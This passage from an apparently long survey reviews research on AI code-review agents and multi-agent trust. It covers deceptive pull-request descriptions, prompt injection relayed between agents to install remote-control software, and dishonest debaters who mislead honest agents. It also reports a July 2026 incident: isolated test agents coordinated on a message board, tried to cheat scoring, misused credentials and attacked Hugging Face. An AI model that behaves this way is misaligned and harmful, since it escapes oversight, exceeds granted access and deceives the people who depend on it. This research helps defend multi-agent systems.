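Claude's review fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing programs and broke 5 of its 83 working ones. GPT-5.5's review fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failing programs and broke 13 of its 106 working ones. As with debate, improvement is harder when the original work is already good. To fix as many of Claude's programs as it broke, GPT-5.5 had to be 10.6 times as likely to fix a failing program as to break a working one, but it was only about 2.4 times as likely.

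Claude working alone did slightly better than the best pairing of a GPT-5.5 draft with a reviewer, and cost $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44. The reviewer submitted a complete program, so it may have partly solved the problem from scratch. The results may therefore reflect how well each model programs as much as how well it reviews.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured defect detection separately from repair. They collected 174 pull requests from 11 open-source Python projects that had each introduced a defect somebody later fixed, and checked whether a reviewer's comments identified that defect. The best two agents, built on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the defects. Both criticized and revised their own reviews before delivering them. This self-revision raised detection for all four models tested, by 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points depending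 on the model and on which of three judge models scored the comments.

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the defects, although the judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A company that only asked its developers whether the comments were useful could miss how few defects it finds. The exact percentages are uncertain because one judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on only 71.7% of a sample of comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Pereira and colleagues advise using review agents to assist people, not to decide what gets merged.

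Newer models did much better in a test that told them to look for security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 265 historical changes to nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all had introduced a vulnerability, and a few were failed repairs. The agents could search the project and use a terminal, and they got credit only for explaining the cause of the flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78.1%, GPT-6 sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%, differences too small to rank the four. MiniMax M3 came last of eight with 32.5%.

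In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. In one change to curl, a program for transferring data, a pointer could still refer to memory the program had already freed. Four agents reported that the program never freed the memory, which is roughly the opposite problem. A programmer who acted on that report could easily leave the real flaw in place or make it worse.

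A reviewer can also block a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, with the paper's own system, PRGuard. PRGuard first names a possible flaw. A separate model call then checks each step of the reasoning against the project's code, and a fixed rule blocks the change only if the evidence supports every step. On 31 vulnerable changes, CodeRabbit blocked 24 but named the right flaw in 16. PRGuard, running on DeepSeek v4-pro, blocked 22 and named the right flaw in 22.

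The gap was widest where the flaw was a missing check, as in the invoice example. Both systems blocked 9 of these 14 changes, but PRGuard named the right flaw in 9 and CodeRabbit in 3. CodeRabbit named none of the 7 flaws whose evidence lay outside the changed files. The comparison may favour PRGuard, because an earlier run of PRGuard with another model found 12 of the 31 flaws.

### False alarms

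A reviewer that rejects everything catches every flaw, so detection rates alone can make an indiscriminate reviewer look good. Chen and colleagues also tested PRGuard on 50 repaired changes. With DeepSeek, it blocked 4 of the 50 repaired changes and 49 of 63 vulnerable ones. At these rates, if 5% of incoming changes were vulnerable, it would block 39 vulnerable changes and 76 sound ones in every thousand, so about two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. Ordinary changes might cause fewer false alarms than these repairs, which all touch security-sensitive code.

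Real mistakes by coding agents are harder to judge. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models, among them GPT-6 Astra and four Claude models, reviewed 1,090 incorrect implementations by coding agents, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Seven of the reviewers, including all the Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the incorrect implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

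A standard measure of how well a reviewer tells the two apart is Youden's $J$:

$$J = \text{share of wrong work rejected} + \text{share of correct work accepted} - 1$$

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin scores about 0. None of the ten reviewers tested scored above 0.15. They might do better with a fuller account of the request or the project, which the experiment didn't test. But making a lenient reviewer stricter would mostly replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

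Other studies also report many false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to have failed its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make them even more critical. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), some combinations of review tool and model made more than seven invalid suggestions per pull request on average. If most comments are wrong, the agent or person who receives them has to check each one before acting on it.

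### Shared blind spots

An author agent and a reviewer agent built on the same model learned from the same data. If that training taught the model something false about how a library function works, the author may misuse the function and the reviewer may not notice. The review then adds less than one by a reviewer with different gaps in knowledge.

There is some evidence that models miss flaws in their own work, but they also catch many of them. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review the security of 89 programs they had written and a logic solver had proved vulnerable. Each model reviewed its own programs, and together they recognized 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, so they could evidently spot many flaws that they had not avoided while writing. However, this count does not include false alarms, so some of the 70 could come from a habit of calling code vulnerable. When GPT-5.5 reviewed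 its own contest programs, it fixed 21 and broke 6, which is better evidence that a model can correct itself.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 documents and programs that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a top-tier model from another developer together found 56.7%. The two Claude reviews also overlapped more, with 52.2% of the errors that either review found appearing in both, compared with 41.2% for Claude and the other model.

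Two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's advantage may come from that model being a better reviewer. The planted errors also differ from the mistakes Claude would make on its own, where a shared blind spot should matter most. Song also warns that some records of Claude's reviews are unverified.

Using different models does not guarantee independent errors either. Song cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025; not the Kim who studied team size). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In the security test by Yang and colleagues, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws, when the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. Shared training data might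 explain this, but so might flaws that are hard for any reviewer or mistakes by the model that graded the answers.

A model may also be too generous to work it recognizes as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own actions as safer and more correct than identical content that the prompt did not attribute to them. The effect was strongest when a model acted and rated the action in the same turn. Moving the review to a fresh session should reduce this bias, but it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. In Song's experiment, review in a fresh session was not significantly better than review in the original conversation.

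### The argument for replacing human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code inspection from people. People review code to find defects, enforce conventions, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes. Monperrus holds that agents can now serve all four purposes at lower cost than developers, who at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. He also argues that having people check agents' code is unstable because agents write more than people can read. The queue grows, and tired reviewers approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests.

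Monperrus's second argument is stronger than the first, which relies heavily on agents' success at repairing known software faults. That success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% on one benchmark in about two years. But an agent repairing a fault starts from somebody's description of it, while a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has described. The low detection rate in *CR-Bench-v2* suggests that this difference matters, because its defects come from the same benchmark. Even if human reviewers have become a formality, agents may not be good enough to replace them.

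Monperrus considers five objections:

- An agent may silently approve a defect that it does not recognize. He proposes several independent reviewers, perhaps built on different models, that must agree before a change goes in. Reviewers should also be able to answer that they don't know.
- An author and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. He would use reviewers that specialize in security.
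- An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the submitted code. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this.
- Reviewers may lack the judgement to keep a system's design coherent. He would leave this to design documents and separate reviews of the architecture.
- When an automated approval causes harm, no named person has made the decision. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for code where the law requires somebody to be accountable.

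His main remedy, a panel that must agree, depends on how independent the reviewers are. For finding flaws, this can be estimated from the results of Yang and colleagues. Their three best agents, which came from three developers, missed 21.9%, 23.8% and 25.3% of the 265 flaws. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed the same flaw only 1.3% of the time, or three or four flaws in total. They all missed 27, or 10.2%. A panel of these three would still have caught far more flaws than any one of them, but adding the other five agents would have caught only four more.

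The panel would also reject every correct change that any one member rejected. If two of the strict reviewers from the BOBA experiment each independently rejected half of the correct implementations, the pair would accept only a quarter. Monperrus does not estimate how often this would happen. His proposal to call in people when agents are uncertain would save some correct changes, but it would also bring back some of the human work he wants to remove.

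### When the author misleads the reviewer

Reviewers read the author's description along with the code. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that description is deceptive. They reversed 150 historical fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities, so that each resulting change reintroduced a vulnerability. Two models then wrote 15 types of misleading description for each change, which produced 2,250 pull requests. To focus on the harder ones, the researchers kept only the 1,062 that at least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had approved.

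Eight models reviewed these in a copy of the real project, where they could read files, search the code and view the list of changes. The instructions did not mention security, and approving a change merged it. Melo and colleagues report refusals, mostly as ranges for particular types of description. The table converts these into approximate approval rates, counting everything a model did not refuse as approved.

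| Reviewer | Approximate approval rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Under 30% for every type of description; under 10% for dense technical jargon |
| GLM-5 | Under 30% for every type of description |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Over 60% for the most effective types; 20% for emotional pressure |
| Kimi K2.5 | Over 60% for the most effective types; 60–70% for dense technical jargon |
| Grok Code Fast | Over 60% for the most effective types; 90% for emotional pressure |
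| Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano | Over 60% for the most effective types |

The figures for Haiku and GPT-5.4-nano are probably too high, because the selection favoured changes they had already approved. A low approval rate doesn't prove good judgement, since the benchmark has no harmless changes and a model that rejected every change would score best. All eight models have newer successors. The reversed repairs were public, so some models may have seen them in training.

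The most effective descriptions made claims that the reviewer could not check, such as that somebody had already approved the change or that other software required it. Acting on such a claim is similar to trusting a sender's claimed role. GLM-5 approved some changes because the description claimed an earlier approval, but it rejected over 80% of them when the same code came with other descriptions. It could evidently detect a problem in the code, but the description changed its verdict.

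Reviewers did better when the changed lines contradicted the description. For example, if an author claimed to have added tests, a reviewer could see that there were none. Weaker models often accepted the claim that another part of the project made a deleted security check unnecessary, without opening that part. GPT-5.5 investigated more and rejected many changes whose descriptions did not match the code. Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly pointed out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews. Frequent tool use was not enough by itself, since DeepSeek V4-Flash typically used its tools at least as often as GPT-5.5 and still approved many more of the changes.

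When a flaw made a program use memory after freeing it, even the strongest reviewers often described the programming error correctly without explaining what an attacker could do with it. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a security reason for rejecting the change in only 30% of these cases, and GPT-5.5 in 20%.

Melo and colleagues recommend that a reviewer first list the author's claims and then test each one against the code, the tests or an independent record, but they did not build such a reviewer. PRGuard similarly treats the author's description, comments and tests as unproven until the project's code supports them. Chen and colleagues warn that hostile text could still bias the model's judgement, because the model must read the text before checking it.

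## Why agents act on what other agents tell them

A reviewer that approves a change because its description says it was already approved is relying on the description instead of the code. Agents rely on each other's messages in much the same way, and usually they have to. For example, a programmer agent can't redo the research agent's reading before starting work. A *trust relation* is a link between two agents in which one acts on the other's messages without the check it would apply to a stranger's.

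An agent may skip that check because the message came through the team's own channel, because the sender claims a role that entitles it to give orders, or because many other agents say or do the same. It may also comply just because it has the permissions the request needs. This is reasonable as long as every message is honest, but an honest agent can pass on text somebody else planted.

### Requests through an internal channel

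Suppose a research agent reads documents and a programmer agent runs commands. The programmer agent receives messages only from the research agent, so every message looks like part of its assigned work. But the channel shows at most who sent a message, not where its contents came from. If the research agent copies an instruction from a document into a message, the instruction appears to come from the research agent, even though an outsider wrote it.

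Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this arrangement with 18 models, all of which now have successors. The attack tried to make an agent install a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The instruction came from the user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent. In the last case, an agent without a terminal read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that had one.

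They tried six versions of the attack text, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. The last column of the table is a tally of their detailed results, which show which versions worked on each model.

| Source of the instruction | Models that complied at least once | Combinations of model and version that worked |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 94.4% | about 74% |
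| A retrieved document | 83.3% | about 58% |
| Another agent | 100% | about 82% |

All 18 models ran the program when another agent asked, including Llama 4, which had resisted the other two routes. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply a looser standard to agents than to people. The middle column supports this only weakly, because one successful attack in up to 18 runs was enough to count a model as failing, and 17 of the 18 models had already failed the direct test.

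The overall rise in compliance from direct to peer requests comes from four models: Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. About a quarter of the versions worked on these four when the user sent them, and about three quarters worked when they came through another agent. The other 14 models complied slightly less often with an agent than with a user.

The route clearly mattered for those four models, but the reason is less clear. Two things changed besides the sender, although Lupinacci and colleagues say that their design isolates trust between agents as the only factor. In the direct and document attacks, the command was surrounded by urgent demands to run it at once and ask no questions. The first agent removed those demands and forwarded only the command, so the second agent had fewer signs of manipulation to notice. The second agent was also told in its role description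 that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which made running their commands its job.

A fairer comparison would have a user send the same bare command to an agent with the same role description. Without that test, the experiment can't separate the effect of trust in a peer from the effect of leaving out suspicious wording. The danger to a team is similar either way, since an agent that only relays a request can remove the wording that would have revealed the attack. The user probably wouldn't notice, because the system usually still answered the original question correctly.

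### Claimed roles

An agent's instructions often say whose requests it should carry out, such as the user's, the lead's or the project manager's. The agent has to work out from the text whether a message comes from that party. If the program that delivers messages attaches the sender's name, the name is as reliable as the program, but if agents write their own names, any of them can claim to be the lead. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security and lists impersonation among the attack channels that multi-agent systems add.

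A message can correctly identify its sender and still contain a false claim. For example, a tester agent can sign its own name and falsely write that the lead has approved a change. The code-review experiments by Melo and colleagues are the best evidence on such claims, since they kept the code the same and varied the description. GLM-5 approved some changes when the description claimed an earlier approval, but rejected most of those same changes without that claim.

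An incident in July 2026 showed how roles can form among agents that start without any. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and each was meant to work in isolation. Some found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they tried to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat.

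The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. One agent with a large remaining budget had begun assigning work to the others, although OpenAI had not put it in charge of anything. METR estimates that while this agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

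Some agents deferred to such coordinators to their own disadvantage. One promised to run an experiment that, if it went wrong, would almost certainly make the agent fail its own task. It reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone the experiment, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it appears to have decided to go ahead.

The board did not verify names, and one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Several agents then began attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages. One agent considered whether to check a signature, apparently didn't, and then reported that it had acted on signed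 authorization. Even a valid signature on this board proved only that the message came from whoever had first claimed the name, not that the sender had the right to issue orders.

### What many peers say or do

Other agents' reports can be good evidence. Suppose an agent believes there is a 20% chance that someone has lifted a restriction on a folder, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a teammate is three times as likely to report the restriction lifted if it has been lifted as if it has not. With $n$ independent reports,

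$$\text{odds after the reports} = \frac{1}{4} \times 3^n$$

If one teammate's report raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 43%, three equally reliable, independent reports raise it to 87%. If all three teammates are repeating one message, their reports count as one, and the probability is only 43%. An agent that reads the three reports on a shared board often can't tell whether they are independent.

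Agents may also follow their peers without weighing evidence. After several messages in which teammates open a folder, the most likely continuation of the text may be another agent opening it too. This conformity is hard to isolate in a debate, because agents also read each other's arguments and may be persuaded by them.

In October 2026, the security company Check Point published an experiment that separates the effect of teammates' arguments from the effect of their actions. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes an agent on a finance team that had to write a report using a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It could obey the rule only by reporting that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point scripted all the teammates' messages and ran each version of the experiment hundreds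 of times.

The researchers tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without further influence. The actual baseline was 33% in the first set of runs and 44% in the main set, so the results below can be compared only within each set.

| Set of runs | What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| First | No added influence | 33% |
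| First | Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% |
| First | Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 9% |
| First | Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| First | One teammate agreed to the rule, then broke it | 48% |
| Main | No teammate changed course | 44% |
| Main | Four agreed to the rule, then broke it | 74% |
| Main | Eight agreed to the rule, then broke it | 98% |

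Arguments for breaking the rule made the agent keep it more often. When a teammate said the agent was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". Teammates who first accepted the rule and then reported opening the folder made the agent break it more often, although they gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same.

The number of rule-breakers can't be the whole explanation. The teammates who insisted that the restriction had been lifted also claimed that several of them had already read the file, yet violations fell to 11%. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like a sign of new information, while arguing for a violation from the start looks like pressure. The agent had also seen an unverified message saying that the restriction was gone, and reversals by teammates who had been following the rule could have made it more believable. If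 so, the agent was partly treating the reversals as evidence.

When eight of the ten teammates stopped following the rule, that also left only two who complied. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a majority that was plainly wrong, but did so less when somebody else dissented. The agent may therefore have responded to the growing number of rule-breakers, the shrinking number of teammates who complied, or both. Testing larger teams would help distinguish these possibilities, because the two numbers could be varied separately.

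In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of them and cited the message about the lifted restriction in the rest. An investigator who read only the agent's account would miss the teammates' influence, which the comparison between runs reveals.

These numbers describe one agent, built on a model that Check Point does not name, in a scenario tuned to leave it undecided. An agent that almost never breaks the rule alone might react much less. Scripted teammates allow exact comparisons but may not write as real agents do. In a follow-up, however, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. Check Point sells a product that blocks unauthorized actions by agents, so it has an interest in finding such a problem. With hundreds of runs, the rise from 44% to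 98% is too large to be chance, but the figures would probably differ for another model or task.

### Peer influence in the Hugging Face incident

The agents on the message board were real and unscripted, and their reasoning refers explicitly to what others were doing. One recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope of its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Laurmaa calls this a message to other agents, but METR presents it as private reasoning, so it shows the agent justifying its decision to itself rather than an attempt to persuade others.

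The timing also fits peer influence. Of the 533 agents METR looked at that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent confirmed that a method of getting in worked. That confirmation gave the others both a practical reason to join and other agents to follow, so we can't separate the two effects from the rise alone.

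METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

- 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs.
- 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work.
- 21 wanted to help their peers or return a favour.

Going by these numbers, most agents seem to have joined because they expected to find something useful. But there was no separate category for imitation, and METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail. If other models explain their actions as poorly as the agent in Check Point's test, a count based on stated motives would also understate peer influence.

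Posts on the board could also steer an agent away from an attack. One agent found a way to send email and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). In another case, an agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as approval. Both agents treated the group as entitled to decide, although it had no authority to permit either action.

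Agents rarely looked for authority elsewhere. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted one. Some took their concerns to the board instead. At least one agent refused to join its peers' attack because it judged the activity malicious.

METR's evidence shows that agents read each other's messages, took on work from them and sometimes cited their peers as a reason for what they did. It can't show how many would have attacked Hugging Face without the others, because there was no comparison group of agents with the same tasks but no board. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, and many faced the same kind of impossible task, so they might have reached the same decision independently. A direct test would restart agents from just before they joined, with and without the other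 agents' messages, but METR couldn't run this test because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and METR had no access to it.

Training is another possible cause. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took messages on the board as instructions. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs that rewarded it. If it can, agents with different training might be much less affected by the same board.

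METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. These reading agents made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed only later, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The short quotations are stronger evidence than the counts or the summaries of agents' goals, but they come from a few agents selected from more than a thousand.

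### The confused deputy

A request can also succeed because of what the receiver can do. In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of a party that lacks them. In the team described earlier, the programmer agent can run commands but the research agent can't. An attacker with no direct access to the terminal can plant an instruction where the research agent will read it. If the research agent forwards the instruction and the programmer agent obeys, the attacker's command runs in the terminal.

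Ordinary permission checks don't necessarily stop this, because they check whether the programmer agent may run commands, which it may, but not on whose behalf it is acting. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, include the problem in a catalogue of threats that they compiled with the help of AI. They point out that when one agent composes a request and another carries it out, the second often lacks the context needed to judge the request and may assume that the first has already checked it. The catalogue describes how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

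The experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues measures whether one agent acts on what another tells it, since the agent that read the poisoned document had no terminal and had to rely on another agent's. They argue that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. Their direct attacks support this, because five of the models recognized a request as malicious and ran the program anyway. Those requests came from a user, so models' readiness to use a tool just because they have it is not limited to messages from other agents.

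A follow-up experiment gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a much narrower tool, intended only for testing a network connection. All three models still used it to run the hostile command when the attack came from the user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent. The receiving agent picked out the network address, the part its tool was meant for, and ignored the rest.

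Greater trust in peers doesn't seem to explain these results, because the peer request should then have worked at least as well as the other two. It seems more likely that, without insistent wording to push them further, the receiving agents used their tools for their obvious purpose. Agents with a terminal ran the command, and agents with the connection test tested an address. The researchers then tried a file-search tool that can also start other programs. All three models carried out the attack at another agent's request, so a tool with a harmless main purpose can still give the sender more power than its designer intended.

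In the Hugging Face incident, an agent also treated being able to do something as permission to do it. It had obtained credentials for a cloud service that it had no right to use. In METR's paraphrase, the agent noted that the board had placed no hold on the credentials and concluded that it was free to find out what they could access.

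## What one dishonest debater can do to a group's answer

A debater controlled by an adversary can make a group less accurate even without a terminal or any other tool. It can vote for a wrong answer, and it can persuade honest agents, who read its arguments, to vote for that answer too. Adding more honest agents is a possible defence against the wrong vote because they can outvote it, but this doesn't stop them from believing a misleading argument.

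### The cost of a wrong vote

A majority vote of three honest agents, each right 70% of the time with independent errors, is right 78.4% of the time. If a dishonest agent that always votes for a wrong answer replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both honest agents are:

$$0.7^2 = 0.49$$

The group has lost 29.4 percentage points before any agent has read a message. It now does worse than one honest agent answering alone.

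In a group of five with one dishonest agent, at least three of the four honest agents must be right:

$$4 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3 + 0.7^4 = 0.412 + 0.240 = 0.652$$

Five honest agents would be right 83.7% of the time, so the wrong vote costs 18.5 points. The cost shrinks as the group grows because one vote is less likely to decide the result. In a group of $2m+1$ agents, replacing an honest agent with a dishonest one matters only if the honest agent would have voted correctly and the other $2m$ agents are evenly split. If each honest agent is right with probability $p$, then

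$$\text{loss} = p \times \binom{2m}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.7$, this gives 29.4 points for three agents, 18.5 for five and 13.0 for seven. Seven is the smallest odd-sized group in which a vote that includes one dishonest agent is still more accurate than a single honest agent.

The loss is smaller when agents share errors. In the earlier example, where honest agents all give the same answer half the time, a vote among three agents is right 74.2% of the time when all three are honest and 59.5% when one is dishonest. This loss of 14.7 points is half the loss with independent agents. Agents that agree more often gain less from voting, but one wrong vote is also less likely to change their result.

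Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the same calculation in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* for three agents that are each right 80% of the time. Making one of them dishonest lowers the vote's accuracy from 89.6% to 64%. They then ran real debates, where the dishonest agent could argue as well as vote.

### Persuasion among GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents

Each debate had three agents and three rounds, counting the initial independent answers as the first. The program gave one agent a wrong answer to defend and repeated that answer to it every round. The other two were honest, and all three ran on the same model. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (legal questions from Supreme Court cases). Amayuelas and colleagues drew 100 questions from each set and ran the test five times.

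They measured persuasion by the change, from the first round to the last, in the accuracy of the majority vote and in agreement with the dishonest agent. Agreement is the average share of the other agents that give the same answer as the dishonest agent. The dishonest agent votes from the first round, so the starting accuracy already includes the effect of its vote. If it persuades the others, accuracy should fall from there and agreement should rise.

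The table shows both measures, along with the honest agents' own accuracy, for the two OpenAI models in the study.

| Model and questions | Honest agents right | Majority vote right | Agreement with dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5% → 28.3% | 47.2% → 21.6% | 22.7% → 62.8% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 61.6% → 33.5% | 55.6% → 26.0% | 32.5% → 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5, MedMCQA | 53.6% → 30.6% | 43.2% → 23.2% | 24.0% → 63.8% |
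| GPT-3.5, Scalr | 53.3% → 32.3% | 43.6% → 21.4% | 15.8% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 66.6% → 65.3% | 57.4% → 60.0% | 33.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 85.0% → 83.5% | 81.0% → 75.0% | 33.5% → 23.5% |
| GPT-4o, MedMCQA | 75.7% → 68.9% | 70.5% → 64.9% | 33.5% → 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, Scalr | 70.0% → 74.9% | 58.1% → 66.9% | 18.1% → 12.2% |

With GPT-3.5, most of the loss in accuracy came from the dishonest agent persuading the honest ones. On TruthfulQA, an honest agent answering alone was right 55.5% of the time. The first-round vote, which included the dishonest agent, was right 47.2% of the time, 8.3 points less. The vote's accuracy fell another 25.6 points over the next two rounds, as the honest agents moved towards the answer the dishonest agent was defending.

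If the agents had answered independently, the expected figure for that first round would be only about 34%, even counting the few questions the dishonest agent answered correctly. The actual figure was probably higher because copies of one model tend to get the same questions right.

With GPT-4o, the dishonest agent lowered the group's accuracy mostly through its own wrong vote. On TruthfulQA, the honest agents' accuracy barely changed, but the group's vote finished 5.3 points below it. On Scalr, the honest agents became more accurate during the debate. Their accuracy fell by more than two points only on MedMCQA.

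The honest agents' own accuracy is a safer measure of persuasion than the change in the vote or the fall in agreement. On MMLU, the vote's accuracy fell six points, while the honest agents' accuracy fell only 1.5. Most of the difference came from the dishonest agent, which answered 33% of the questions correctly in the first round despite its instructions, and 16% in the last. Its vote did more harm as the debate went on, but it convinced few of the others. The fall in agreement is also ambiguous, because an honest agent that agrees with a correct answer has not been misled.

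GPT-4o may have been better at resisting bad arguments, worse at making them, or less willing to make them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the dishonest agent and its listeners always ran on the same model. Testing a GPT-4o persuader in a group of GPT-3.5 agents, and the reverse, would have separated them. The vote's accuracy fell by between 8.6 and 25.4 points with three small open models on the same four sets of questions. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the results are more useful for showing how the two effects can differ than for predicting what current models would do.

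GPT-3.5 might have lost some of this accuracy even without an adversary. Models sometimes change an answer when asked to reconsider it, and Wynn and colleagues found that discussion among honest agents often lowers accuracy. These effects are unlikely to explain most of the 27-point fall on TruthfulQA, especially since agreement with the dishonest agent rose by 40 points at the same time.

The attack was stronger when the dishonest agent could choose the most persuasive of several drafts. GPT-3.5's vote on TruthfulQA then lost 32.4 points instead of 25.6, and GPT-4o's vote lost 5.0 points instead of gaining 2.6. Giving the dishonest agent background reading on the question had a smaller effect, and slightly weakened the attack with GPT-3.5.

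Amayuelas and colleagues also tried warning the honest agents that others might be trying to mislead them. They found that this helped with most models but not all, and judged it insufficient. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* tests a similar setup, in which a team leader discusses a problem with an adviser that gives misleading advice. In the standard version, the leader's instructions include a warning about the adviser. The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names, so a warning that works in one team may fail in another.

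### Whether more agents or rounds help

Amayuelas and colleagues varied the group size from two to six agents. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by a similar proportion from round to round. This may be because a larger group dilutes one wrong vote, but every honest agent still reads the dishonest agent's arguments.

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a single dishonest agent lowered a debating group's overall accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding more agents or more rounds did not reliably protect the debate. Letting the dishonest agent retrieve documents could make its flawed arguments more credible, even when the retrieval worked poorly.

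Whether extra agents help depends on how often the honest agents are still right when they vote. The table below gives the probability that more than half the group votes correctly, assuming independent errors. In each of the last three columns, the group includes one dishonest agent.

| Group size | All honest, each right 70% of the time | One dishonest, others still right 70% | One dishonest, others persuaded down to 60% | One dishonest, others persuaded down to 40% |
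|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 47.5% | 17.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 54.4% | 17.9% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.6% | 59.4% | 17.4% |

Adding honest agents gradually restores the accuracy of the group's vote if they remain right more often than wrong, but has almost no effect if persuasion has lowered their accuracy to 40%. GPT-3.5's honest agents were right about 30% of the time by the end of the debates. A correct answer could still win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes were split among several options, but the persuaded agents in these debates tended to move to the same wrong answer.

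Additional rounds of debate add no votes, but they give honest agents another chance to notice a mistake and the dishonest agent another chance to argue. Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA and found that agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Persuaded agents also argue for the wrong answer, so any agent still holding the correct one reads more messages against it.

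### One agent that speaks as several

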